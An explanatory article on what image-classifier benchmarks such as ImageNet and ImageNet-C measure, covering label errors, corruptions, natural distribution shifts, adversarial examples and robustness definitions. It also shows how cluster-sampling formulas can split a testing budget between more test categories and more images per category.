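# Choosing test inputs for image classifiers: why a benchmark is only a sample, and how to make it varied and affordable

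## What does a benchmark score for an image classifier measure?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital image one label from a fixed list. A classifier for wildlife camera pictures, for example, might choose among "fox", "badger", "deer" and "nothing there". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks. Engineers train a network by gradually adjusting its internal numbers until its labels agree with those that people have given to a large collection of images, called the training set. They then test the network on a second collection, the test set, which people have also labelled but which was not used in training. They mark each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the label people gave the image. A benchmark is a test set that many researchers share, together with a rule for scoring it.

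The usual example is ImageNet, a database of some 14 million photographs filed under nearly 22,000 nouns. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest that turned part of it into a benchmark. The version that has lasted, from 2012, has 1,000 classes (120 of them dog breeds), 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class), and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers keep private. The organisers found the photographs by typing class names and synonyms, in several languages, into image search engines, then paid online workers to vote on whether each picture showed the object.

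Outsiders cannot score the hidden images, so researchers report results on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which in practice serve as the test set. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) consider this a weakness, because the set meant for tuning a classifier is also used to judge it.

### How accuracy is computed

*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which resizes each image to 256 by 256 pixels, crops it to the central 224 by 224 and rescales the colour values. That leaves 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The network performs a long series of calculations on them and returns a score for every class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. Running the network once on one image is called a forward pass, the basic unit for measuring how much computation an evaluation takes. The ImageNet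 validation set takes 50,000 forward passes.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of right answers:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x_i$ the $i$-th image, $y_i$ its correct label and $n$ the number of images. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. A classifier that labels 42,000 of 50,000 images correctly scores 84%.

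The contest itself used a more forgiving rule. Each ImageNet photograph has only one label, even if it shows both a strawberry and an apple, and nothing in the photograph indicates which fruit the label names. Russakovsky and colleagues therefore let each entry give five labels per image and counted the answer as correct if any of them matched. By this top-5 measure, the winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). A trained human has an error rate of about 5%, and the organisers retired the classification contest.

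Researchers still report top-1 accuracy. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) lists widely used classifiers with scores from 78.4% to 87.5%. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% for a model built by training a large network on other data, then training only a simple final layer on top of it.

Errors in the test labels directly affect these scores. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand and found 5 errors. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the images show objects from more than one class, and 3.8% show none of the 1,000 classes. The later team probably found a higher error rate partly because it applied a stricter standard. It rewrote class definitions and investigated lookalike species, finding, for example, that a snake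 labelled "Saharan horned viper" was a sidewinder. The new labels raise the measured accuracy of conventionally trained classifiers by up to 1.2%, a small change overall but enough to reorder classifiers whose scores differ by a fraction of a point.

### Images unlike the training images

Even if every label were correct, accuracy on the validation set would measure only how well a classifier does on photographs similar to its training data. The organisers collected the validation photographs in much the same way as the training photographs, so both come from roughly the same distribution, meaning a rule, usually unknown, that fixes how probable each combination of image and label is. During training, a classifier learns whatever regularities work on that distribution, including accidental ones. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises cars by the highway behind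 them. If the test photographs also show cars on highways, its accuracy is high, and no one can tell from the score that it relies on the highway.

Camera angle is another such accident. As *Objaverse* (2022) points out, people tend to photograph objects from the front, and hardly anyone photographs a television from the floor behind it. The paper tested classifiers on 3D models of objects rendered from random angles, and they did far worse on the unusual views.

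Researchers test for this kind of problem with corruptions, natural shifts and attacks. A corruption changes an image's appearance but not its correct label. For example, if a program draws falling snow across a photograph of a school bus that a classifier labels correctly, a person still sees a school bus, but the classifier may now return a different label. Blur, fog, sensor noise and heavy file compression are also corruptions. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies each corruption to the ImageNet validation images at five strengths, called severities, so the snow might range from a flurry to a near whiteout. Severities are comparable only within one corruption, because fog at severity 3 can hide an object that stays clearly visible under a brightness change at severity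 3.

Corruptions still harm large networks trained on large datasets. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six networks from two families, OpenAI's CLIP (trained on 400 million images) and Meta's DINOv2 (trained on 142 million), under nine everyday changes such as compression, fog and altered contrast. It found that the networks were generally not robust. Blur like that produced by frosted glass cut the accuracy of one ImageNet classifier by 9.4%.

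A natural shift is a difference between training and test images that comes from how people took or collected real photographs, not from editing them. For the test set in *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu and colleagues collected photographs with backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints chosen at random. A photograph might show, for example, a kitchen chair lying on its side on a bathroom floor, seen from above. They reported a drop in performance of 40–45% compared with other benchmarks. This figure probably overstates the effect of odd angles because, according to the reanalysis *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), the original test ran classifiers on whole cluttered scenes rather than on the labelled object alone.

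A natural shift can also be almost invisible. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the ImageNet test set by following the original recipe as closely as they could, using the same photo-sharing site, a similar period and the same instructions to workers. The accuracy of the best classifier of the time fell from 83% on the old images to 72% on the new ones. The ranking of classifiers barely changed, which is evidence against the suspicion that developers had merely tuned their networks to the old images. The new photographs were slightly harder, and when the team kept only the easiest candidates, accuracies returned almost exactly to their old levels.

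An attack is a distortion optimised to make a particular classifier err. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a pattern too faint for any viewer to notice to a picture of a panda, and the network's answer became "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence. To make the pattern, they worked out whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the network's error, then moved every value by the same tiny step in that direction. The panda is the standard illustration of an attack, and reviews such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprint it.

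They explain that such a small change is enough because its effects add up across the inputs. Suppose a classifier's output is a weighted sum of $n$ input numbers, and the weights have average size $m$. Moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by $\epsilon m n$. Each input contributes a negligible amount, but all 150,528 contributions have the same sign. In random noise of the same size, the contributions mostly cancel.

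Good results on one of these families do not guarantee good results on another. Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions for *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They found that robustness to artificial changes, such as corruptions and attacks, often brought little or no robustness to natural shifts.

Taori and colleagues also showed that a score on shifted photographs is easy to misread. Suppose one classifier goes from 80% on ordinary photographs to 75% on shifted ones, and another goes from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on shifted photographs, but the first lost much less accuracy, and Taori and colleagues call it more robust. They measure robustness as a classifier's accuracy on shifted photographs minus the accuracy that standard classifiers with the same ordinary score tend to reach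 on them. Someone choosing a classifier to use now may reasonably care more about the second classifier's 76% on shifted photographs.

### The average case and the worst case

Two definitions, both stated as accuracies and not as losses of accuracy, underlie most robustness benchmarks. Hendrycks and Dietterich define average-case robustness to corruptions as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

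In the formula, an image $x$ and its correct label $y$ are drawn at random from the distribution $D$. A corruption $c$ is a function that alters an image, so $c(x)$ might be the school bus in moderate snow. The classifier $f$ labels the altered image, and $P(f(c(x))=y)$ is the probability that the label is right. $C$ is the distribution of corruptions, which should match how often each occurs in the world. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this probability over corruptions, weighting each by its probability under $C$.

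Average-case robustness depends a good deal on the weight given to each type of corruption. A classifier might have 70% accuracy in fog, 60% under blur and 40% in snow. In a place where 50% of the corrupted images are foggy, 30% blurred and 20% snowy, its average-case robustness is 61%. Where 10% are foggy, 10% blurred and 80% snowy, it is 45%.

Worst-case robustness replaces the average with an adversary who picks the most harmful permitted change:

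$$P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \delta\in\Delta\big)$$

The perturbation $\delta$ is a list of small numbers, one to add to each colour value of the image. $\Delta$ is the set of allowed perturbations, for instance all those that change no value by more than a small limit $\epsilon$. An image counts as right only if the classifier labels it correctly under every perturbation in $\Delta$, because an adversary needs only one failure. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) expresses the same quantity as a risk, the expected loss under the worst choice of $\delta$ for each image. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label, worst-case robustness is one minus that risk.

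It matters that the adversary chooses a perturbation for each image. Hendrycks and Dietterich print a version in which the adversary must choose one $\delta$ for all images, which makes it much weaker. Suppose there are ten images and a hundred permitted perturbations, and exactly one perturbation makes the classifier err on each image, a different one each time. Accuracy averaged over all perturbations is then 99%. If the adversary must use the same perturbation on every image, it can cause only one error, so accuracy is 90%, but if it can choose separately for each image, accuracy falls to 0%.

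The 99% figure is the better description when images are altered by chance, for example by weather. The 0% figure is better when the images come from someone who might study the classifier to find its errors, such as a person trying to get a banned picture past a filter. Robey and colleagues propose a measure between these two, which counts an image as wrong only if more than a chosen share of perturbations fool the classifier. With that share set at 1%, the classifier in the example scores 100%.

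A worst-case figure is a guarantee only within $\Delta$, as Mucsányi and colleagues stress. If $\Delta$ limits each colour value to a tiny change, for example, it can exclude sliding the whole photograph sideways by one pixel. A viewer wouldn't notice that shift, but it can change individual colour values by large amounts, particularly along the edges of objects.

### A population and a finite list

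Both definitions begin with $(x,y)\sim D$, a draw from the distribution of all the labelled images the classifier might receive. Nobody can write $D$ down, so, as Robey and colleagues note, nobody can evaluate an average over it. Recht and colleagues explain that researchers instead compute the error on a test set $S$ and treat it as a proxy for the error over $D$. If $S$ is a random draw of 10,000 images from $D$, chance moves the measured accuracy by at most about one percentage point either way, at 95% confidence. The best classifier lost 11 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, which also had 10,000 images, so chance cannot have caused the drop. The original and rebuilt sets came from slightly different populations, despite the team's efforts to make them alike.

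Robustness scores have the same problem. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) considers scores based on how much one can alter each test image before the label changes. Removing the most fragile image from the test set is likely to change the worst-case score, and the mean score depends on the proportion of easy and hard images in the set.

Corruptions are harder to sample than photographs. A team can go out and collect more photographs, but there is no store of all possible corruptions from which to draw a random $c$. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) calls measurement over every possible corruption "an ill-posed problem" and gives that as the reason researchers turned to standard benchmarks. The expectation in the average-case formula covers every corruption that can occur, at every strength, weighted by how often it occurs,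 while ImageNet-C has fifteen corruption programs with five settings each. The worst-case formula covers every permitted change to every image that could arise, but an attack benchmark can try only some of those changes, on the images that somebody collected.

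## Why can no benchmark test every input?

The simplest argument is a count. A classifier for 224 by 224 colour images receives 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of different images it could receive is

$$256^{224\times 224\times 3} = 256^{150{,}528} \approx 10^{362{,}507}$$

There are too many possible images to test even when the images are small. *80 million tiny images*, by Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, uses pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, about the smallest size at which people can still recognise a scene. About $10^{7{,}400}$ different images of that size are possible, while a person who saw 30 frames a second for 100 years would see about $10^{11}$.

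Nearly all of these images are noise, so the count overstates how many inputs a benchmark needs to cover. Picking every colour value at random produces something like the static on an untuned television. *Recomposed realities* (2025) prints four such images beside four photographs, and they are easy to tell apart. Nobody needs a label for static, so a benchmark loses nothing by leaving it out. Torralba and colleagues made this point themselves, and it gave them hope that a large enough collection would contain a close match for any new photograph.

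### Counting only plausible images

Pavlidis (2009), in *The Number of All Possible Meaningful or Discernible Pictures*, counted only pictures that a camera could have taken. If a photograph of bright sky is divided into a 10 by 10 grid and each square either contains a flying bird or is empty, there are $2^{100}$ possible pictures, more than $10^{30}$, and all of them are believable. A 20 by 20 grid with 100 options per square gives $10^{800}$. People can also tell many such pictures apart. In an informal trial with 6 by 6 grids, which allow about 69 billion pictures, viewers spotted a change in one square within a second or two.

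But the correct label for all these pictures is "bird", and a classifier that labels a few thousand of them correctly may well do the same for the rest. Counting changes that are known to cause errors, such as the fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C, is more informative. If each corruption is either absent or present at one of five severities, there are $6^{15}$ combinations, or about $4.7 \times 10^{11}$. Applying them all to the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs would produce about $2.4 \times 10^{16}$ images, and a computer that classified 10,000 images a second would need about 75,000 years to get through them.

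This figure depends heavily on which combinations one counts. Many are useless as tests, because a person could not label a photograph with the heaviest snow, fog, frost and blur all at once. Allowing at most three corruptions at a time leaves 59,576 combinations, which the same computer would finish in about three and a half days. Testers can save more time by choosing combinations systematically.

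However, six options per corruption leave out a great deal. Real fog has more than five strengths. The order of corruptions also matters, because blurring a noisy picture smooths the noise away, whereas noise added after blurring stays sharp. Hendrycks and Dietterich generated a different fog cloud for each image, but countless other clouds were possible. The 50,000 photographs are also only a few of those that people have taken. Exhaustive testing is therefore possible if "every input" is defined narrowly enough, but not for all the inputs a classifier might receive in ordinary use.

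### New kinds of input

Nobody has a complete list of what to test, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't let a benchmark cover every input. Companies release new cameras and photo filters, and photographs may show weather that a classifier's designers never considered. Cars and mobile phones changed so much in the decade after ImageNet appeared that Recht and colleagues avoided newer photographs when they rebuilt its test set. Attackers also deliberately create new kinds of input, and Hendrycks and Dietterich noted that by 2019 new attacks had often quickly defeated the many defences researchers had proposed.

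The list of test sets for ImageNet classifiers has grown over time. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) describe several additions in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*. One contains hand-drawn sketches, another artistic renditions of objects, and another photographs chosen because common networks got them wrong. For their own study, Laugros and colleagues listed 40 corruptions and acknowledged that they could have chosen a different list.

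A new photo filter can change which test categories are worth including, because it changes which images people give to classifiers and how often. It doesn't add to the set of possible images, since every picture it can produce is already among the $10^{362{,}507}$ possible images.

### The polling reply

Opinion pollsters face a similar problem and have a good solution. They don't interview everyone. A random sample of a thousand voters gives much the same precision in a country of 5 million as in one of 500 million. By the same reasoning, testers could draw images at random and calculate how far the result is likely to be from the truth. The usual 95% confidence interval is

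$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured accuracy and $n$ the number of test images. For an accuracy of 76% on 50,000 images, the margin is about 0.4 percentage points. The size of the population does not appear in the formula. If the classifier is right on 76% of the population, each random draw has a 76% chance of being one it gets right, whether the population has a million images or $10^{30}$. Only luck in the $n$ draws separates the measured accuracy from the true one. Lecture notes from Oberlin College conclude that the interval should also contain "the true accuracy on all possible data".

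Within a single test category, the number of possible images hardly matters, because testers can estimate accuracy from a sample. Suppose the category is fog at severity 3 on photographs like those in ImageNet. A program can add fog to any photograph, so testers can produce as many foggy images as they like, and 50,000 are enough to estimate accuracy closely. The remaining uncertainty is sampling error, which comes from testing a limited number of images within a test category. Testers can reduce it by testing more images, but halving it takes four times as many.

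*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three strict conditions that are together sufficient for this inference. The test images must be independent of the classifier (for example, not used to train it), they must be independent random draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. The score is then a good estimate of accuracy on that distribution, but not necessarily on any other. The classifier ResNet-152, for example, had a 95% interval of 77.9% to 78.7% on the original ImageNet validation set but scored only 67.0% on the set that Recht and colleagues rebuilt.

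### Why polling fails across test categories

Pollsters can draw voters at random because they have a sampling frame, a list of everyone they might select, such as the electoral register. No such list exists for the kinds of input a classifier might meet. Benchmark designers include the corruptions they think of and know how to program, so the fifteen in ImageNet-C are not a random sample, and the polling formula can't give a margin of error for the choice of corruptions. Benchmarks for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, have the same problem. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026) concludes that results on several such benchmarks can't support claims about future agents without a sampling frame, or at least a good reason to treat the agents already tested as interchangeable with later ones.

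The uncertainty that comes from which test categories a benchmark includes is called selection error. Suppose that a classifier has these accuracies:

| Test category | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Changed brightness | 80% |
| File compression | 70% |
| Fog | 65% |
| Snow | 50% |
| Motion blur | 40% |
| Frosted glass | 25% |

A team that tests the first three categories reports an average of 72%, and a team that tests the last three reports 38%. If both teams use 50,000 images per category, sampling error is less than half a percentage point, so the gap comes almost entirely from which categories they chose. Testing another million foggy photographs would not narrow it. Each team has 150,000 results but only three categories, so a tester with a fixed budget has to weigh adding images against adding categories.

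A complete list of categories would still not be enough, because an average also needs weights. Hendrycks and Dietterich count all fifteen corruptions equally in their summary score. For each corruption, they divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. ResNet-50 made 57% as many errors as AlexNet under changed brightness and 89% as many under frosted-glass blur. Its score is 76.7% with equal weights, but it could be almost anything between 57% and 89% with weights that matched the conditions in a particular place, even if these fifteen corruptions were the only ones.

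*Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) finds the same two kinds of uncertainty in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models covering many subjects. When a random subset of questions is used to estimate a model's score on the whole exam, the only uncertainty comes from which questions were drawn. An estimate of the model's ability across all possible subjects must also allow for differences between subjects. Treating every question as an independent trial ignores those differences and makes the interval too narrow.

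### Filling the gaps between tests

Engineers often test a few points and infer what happens between them, which is reasonable for a single corruption. If a classifier has 70% accuracy in fog at severity 2 and 50% at severity 4, its accuracy at severity 3 is probably between the two. The inference works because severity is an ordered scale and average accuracy tends to fall steadily along it.

No comparable scale runs from fog to pixelation. One could treat each of the 150,528 colour values as its own scale, but a grid with only the lowest and highest setting of each would already have about $10^{45{,}313}$ points. A classifier that labels one image correctly can also fail on a nearly identical one. An attack can change its answer with a pattern too faint to see, and changes not meant to fool it sometimes do the same. Hendrycks and Dietterich made sequences of more than 30 frames in which,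 for example, a photograph slides sideways one pixel at a time, and found that the predictions of networks at the time were surprisingly unstable. A network could label the first and last frames correctly and still get one in the middle wrong.

Results carry over between similar corruptions. Laugros and colleagues sorted their 40 corruptions into six groups, such as blurs and colour distortions, and measured how much accuracy 21 classifiers lost under each one. They then calculated how closely the losses matched for every pair of corruptions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The average was 0.67 for pairs within a group and 0.10 for pairs from different groups. Results on one blur are thus a fair guide to results on another, but a very poor guide to results on colour distortions.

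In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) tested several methods that had raised scores on ImageNet-C by training networks on altered images. They chose new corruptions that looked as unlike those in ImageNet-C as possible. The methods did much worse on the new corruptions, although some kept part of their advantage. One reason is that an altered training image can resemble a test corruption without being the same. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a picture looks much like motion blur, and training on such pictures improved accuracy under motion blur.

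Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains the general problem with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. This fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but it fits equally well the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue", meaning green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The two hypotheses differ only on emeralds that haven't been examined by that date. Similarly, a high score on ImageNet-C fits both the hypothesis that a classifier copes with corruptions in general and the hypothesis that it copes only with corruptions that look like those in ImageNet-C. Testing the classifier on more images made by the same fifteen programs can't show which hypothesis is correct.

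Goodman's puzzle applies to all reasoning from past cases, including weather forecasting, so on its own it is no special objection to benchmarks. It matters here because the second hypothesis is realistic, and the results of Mintun and colleagues largely support it for the methods they tested. Reynolds thinks evaluators can still support a limited claim by sampling the cases it covers, or by deliberately varying the conditions that might make it false. Adding more subject areas does not by itself show that a result extends beyond them.

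### How much an incomplete benchmark is worth

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no benchmark can be general. The title comes from a 1974 *Sesame Street* book in which the puppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms follow arbitrary themes, such as small things, and it includes everything else only through a door to the outside. They compare influential benchmarks such as ImageNet to this museum. People built these benchmarks from the data they had available, and researchers then treated high scores as progress towards general abilities. Enlarging a benchmark would not make it general, because somebody would still have to choose what to add.

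Martin (2022), director of Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, argues in *AI off the Rails* that a larger dataset does not help either, because the internet holds an enormous number of images but nobody organised it as a sample of anything. Torralba and colleagues had earlier found a simple example in their 79 million web images, where objects tend to be large and centred.

Raji and colleagues are right that selection is the weak point, and their argument holds however many images there are. But it applies only to claims that a benchmark is general, not to a tester's report of 72% accuracy on three named corruptions.

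There is also evidence that incomplete benchmarks can be useful. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts many criticisms of benchmarks, including that results often fail to carry over to the real world, but argues that rankings carry over far better than scores. Researchers built a dataset, ImageNot, from noisy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as they could in everything but size. When they trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. After reviewing several such comparisons, Freiesleben and Zezulka similarly conclude that ImageNet is a sound basis for judging which classifiers are better at labelling images, but not for predicting how accurate a classifier will be on other images.

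The defence that rankings carry over is weaker for robustness, because those rankings are by accuracy, mostly on one collection of images or another. Laugros and colleagues measured accuracy lost under corruption, and their correlation of 0.10 means that a classifier that withstands one kind of corruption well may be among the worst under another. The problem may be smaller than this figure implies, because they deliberately included classifiers trained to withstand particular changes. But Hardt also warns that rankings become less stable when a benchmark combines many different tasks, and averaging over fifteen corruptions is somewhat like combining tasks.

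A ranking is also not enough for someone deciding whether to use a classifier at all, because the best of ten classifiers for wildlife cameras may still miss half the badgers in fog.

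## Should a fixed budget buy more test categories or more images in each?

Creating a test category costs money, and so does running a classifier on each image in it. The best way to divide a budget depends on these two costs and on how much the classifier's accuracy varies across categories.

### What an evaluation costs

Testing a classifier on corrupted images takes one forward pass for each combination of photograph, corruption and severity. ImageNet-C has 50,000 photographs and 75 pairs of corruption and severity, so testing one classifier on all of it takes 3.75 million forward passes.

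Researchers usually run image classifiers on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and often rent the chips by the hour. In late November 2026, Nvidia's widely used H100 GPU rented for about $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). If an H100 labels 1,000 images a second, a cautious rate for a mid-sized network such as ResNet-50, the whole benchmark takes 63 minutes and costs about $3.

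H100 rental prices differ between sellers. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an hourly price of $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. The largest cloud companies charge more. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, lists machines with eight H100s at $55.04 an hour from Amazon ($6.88 per chip) and $98.32 from Microsoft ($12.29 per chip). Even at Microsoft's per-chip price, a run through ImageNet-C costs only about $13.

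Attacks take far more computation, because an attacker usually improves the distortion in many small steps. Each step needs a forward pass and a backward pass, which finds how to change the colour values and takes about twice as long, so an attack of 100 steps takes as much computation as 300 forward passes per image. Large comparisons also take a lot of computation. With 50,000 images per condition, testing Taori and colleagues' 204 classifiers under their 213 conditions would take 2.2 billion forward passes and cost about $1,800. Hendrycks and Dietterich limited their test on sequences of frames to ten kinds of change to save evaluation time.

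Human work often costs more than computation. Laugros and colleagues point out that a program can corrupt photographs that already have labels, whereas a benchmark of natural shifts needs new photographs and people to label them. Testers may also want a human baseline, which is people's accuracy on the same images, to check that the objects are still recognisable.

Testing commercial multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in text, also costs money, because many run only on their owners' computers and testers pay for every request. To use one as an image classifier, a tester has to send the list of permitted labels with each image, and including 1,000 class names raises the price.

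The table gives rough totals. The H100 price is a market rate, and the other prices and speeds are round numbers for illustration.

| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier on ImageNet-C | 1,000 images a second, $2.95 an hour | $3 |
| An attack benchmark of the same size | 100 steps per image | $920 |
| Human baseline | 100 images from each of 75 pairs, three people, 10 seconds an image, $20 an hour | $1,250 |
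| A commercial model on ImageNet-C | a tenth of a cent per image | $3,750 |
| Labels for 50,000 new photographs | ten votes per photograph, 2 cents a vote | $10,000 |

A new corruption takes human work too. Someone has to write the program, set the severities and look at the results.

### A formula for dividing the budget

People who plan household surveys face the same choice. They decide how many villages or city districts to visit and how many households to survey in each, and travelling to another village costs more than visiting another household in the same one. *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys* (Aliaga and Ren, 2006) uses a formula from William Cochran's 1977 textbook on sampling. The formula also applies to benchmarks if test categories replace villages and images replace households.

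Suppose a tester draws $K$ categories at random from a very large collection and tests $n$ random images in each. The result for image $j$ in category $k$, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label, is

$$y_{kj} = \mu + c_k + e_{kj}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average error rate over the whole collection, $c_k$ is how much harder or easier category $k$ is than average, and $e_{kj}$ is what remains, the luck of the particular image. Let $B$ be the variance of $c_k$ (its average squared distance from zero) and $W$ the variance of $e_{kj}$ within a category. Averaging over $n$ images divides $W$ by $n$ but leaves $c_k$ alone, because every image in the category shares it. The measured error rate of one category therefore has variance $B + W/n$. Averaging over $K$ categories divides all of that by $K$:

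$$\text{variance of the mean} = \frac{B}{K} + \frac{W}{Kn}$$

The first term of this variance is selection error, and the second is sampling error. Adding categories shrinks both, but adding images to each category shrinks only the sampling error. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one.

### Ten corruptions as an example

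Mintun and colleagues published error rates for two ResNet-50 networks on ten corruptions that are not in ImageNet-C. The "baseline" network was trained in the ordinary way. The other was trained with AutoAugment, which alters the training images according to rules found by a computer search. Each error rate is an average over five severity levels.

| Corruption | Baseline error (%) | AutoAugment error (%) | Reduction (points) |
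|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-noise sample | 68.6 | 54.8 | 13.8 |
| Plasma noise | 71.7 | 68.3 | 3.4 |
| Checkerboard | 49.4 | 43.8 | 5.6 |
| Concentric sine waves | 84.7 | 86.5 | −1.8 |
| Single-frequency noise | 79.0 | 78.8 | 0.2 |
| Brownish noise | 37.5 | 34.5 | 3.0 |
| Perlin noise | 34.3 | 33.8 | 0.5 |
| Sparkles | 32.4 | 36.1 | −3.7 |
| Inverse sparkles | 76.7 | 77.1 | −0.4 |
| Refraction | 42.8 | 43.8 | −1.0 |

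The baseline's average error is 57.7%. Its ten error rates have a standard deviation of 20.4 points, so $B$ is about $20.4^2 = 416$. Within a category with error rate $p$, the variance of a right-or-wrong result is $p(1-p)$. The average over the ten categories is 0.207, or 2,066 in squared percentage points, and that is $W$. With 50,000 images in each category, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{416}{10} + \frac{2{,}066}{10 \times 50{,}000}} \approx 6.5 \text{ points}$$

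With 500 images in each, it is still 6.5 points. Other ways of dividing the images give very different results:

| Categories | Images in each | Total images | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 500,000 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 6.8 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 2.1 |

With ten randomly chosen categories, the standard error of the average cannot fall below 6.5 points, no matter how many images are used. Half a million images in those ten categories estimate the average no more precisely than 60 images, each from a different randomly chosen category. To reduce the standard error to 2 points, a tester would need at least 104 categories.

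Medical researchers know this limit from trials that assign whole schools or villages to a treatment. They use the intracluster correlation, $B/(B+W)$, to measure how alike the members of a group are. It is the share of all variation that comes from differences between groups. *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters* (Copas and Hooper, 2021) explains that a few large groups are as informative as many small ones when the correlation is near 0, but that a trial needs many groups, and their size hardly matters, when it is near 1. The correlation for the ten corruptions is 0.17. Aliaga and Ren found an average of 0.06 for indicators in 48 household surveys, and 0.22 for whether a mother had medical help at a birth, which depends heavily on where she lives.

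### The best number of images per category

Suppose a new category costs $a$ to create and each image in it costs $b$. A budget $C$ then buys $K = C/(a+bn)$ categories. Substituting this into the variance formula gives

$$\frac{(B + W/n)(a + bn)}{C} = \frac{1}{C}\left(aB + bW + bBn + \frac{aW}{n}\right)$$

Only the last two terms in the brackets depend on $n$. One grows with $n$ and the other shrinks, their product is constant, and their sum is therefore smallest when they are equal. That happens at

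$$n = \sqrt{\frac{a}{b} \cdot \frac{W}{B}}$$

The best number of images per category does not depend on the budget $C$, so a tester with more money should buy more categories of the same size. A lecture handout, *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (2025), gives an example with a budget of 100, a cost of 10 per group and a cost of 1 per member. When the groups differ greatly, the best plan takes about 2 members from each of 8 groups. When the groups are much more alike, it takes about 17 members from each of 3 or 4 groups.

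For the ten corruptions, $W/B$ is about 5, so the best $n$ is about $2.2\sqrt{a/b}$. A team with $100,000 for natural photographs might pay $2,000 to organise each new collection and 20 cents to label each photograph. The best number is then about 220 photographs per collection, and the team can afford 48 collections. If natural shifts vary as much as these corruptions do, its standard error would be 3.0 points. With 50,000 photographs per collection, it could afford only eight collections, and the standard error would be 7.2 points.

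The formula gives a different answer for corruptions, because forward passes are so cheap. If writing and checking a new corruption takes a day of work worth $500, and a classifier labels 1,000 images a second on a $2.95 chip, the best $n$ is about 55,000 images per corruption. That is slightly more than the whole validation set, so a team testing one classifier may as well use every photograph, although using only 500 would increase its standard error by only about half a percent. But a team writes a corruption once, while researchers pay for the forward passes every time they test another classifier. For a benchmark that will serve 10,000 classifiers, each image requires 10,000 passes, and the best $n$ falls to about 550.

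Testers seldom know $B$ and $W$ in advance, but a bad guess usually does little harm. A survey in Haiti interviewed 33 women per area. Aliaga and Ren calculate that the best number was 13, but that interviewing 33 made the standard error only 11% larger. In six of the eight countries they examined, the increase was 3% or less.

There may also be fewer categories than the formula gives, in which case, according to the handout, one should sample from all of them. This applies to someone who downloads ImageNet-C, because its fifteen programs are already written. Such a tester should include all fifteen and use fewer images in each. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) did this with a version that has 19 corruptions. It drew 100,000 random images at each severity, or about 5,300 per corruption, so each classifier needed 500,000 forward passes instead of the 4.75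 million for the full set.

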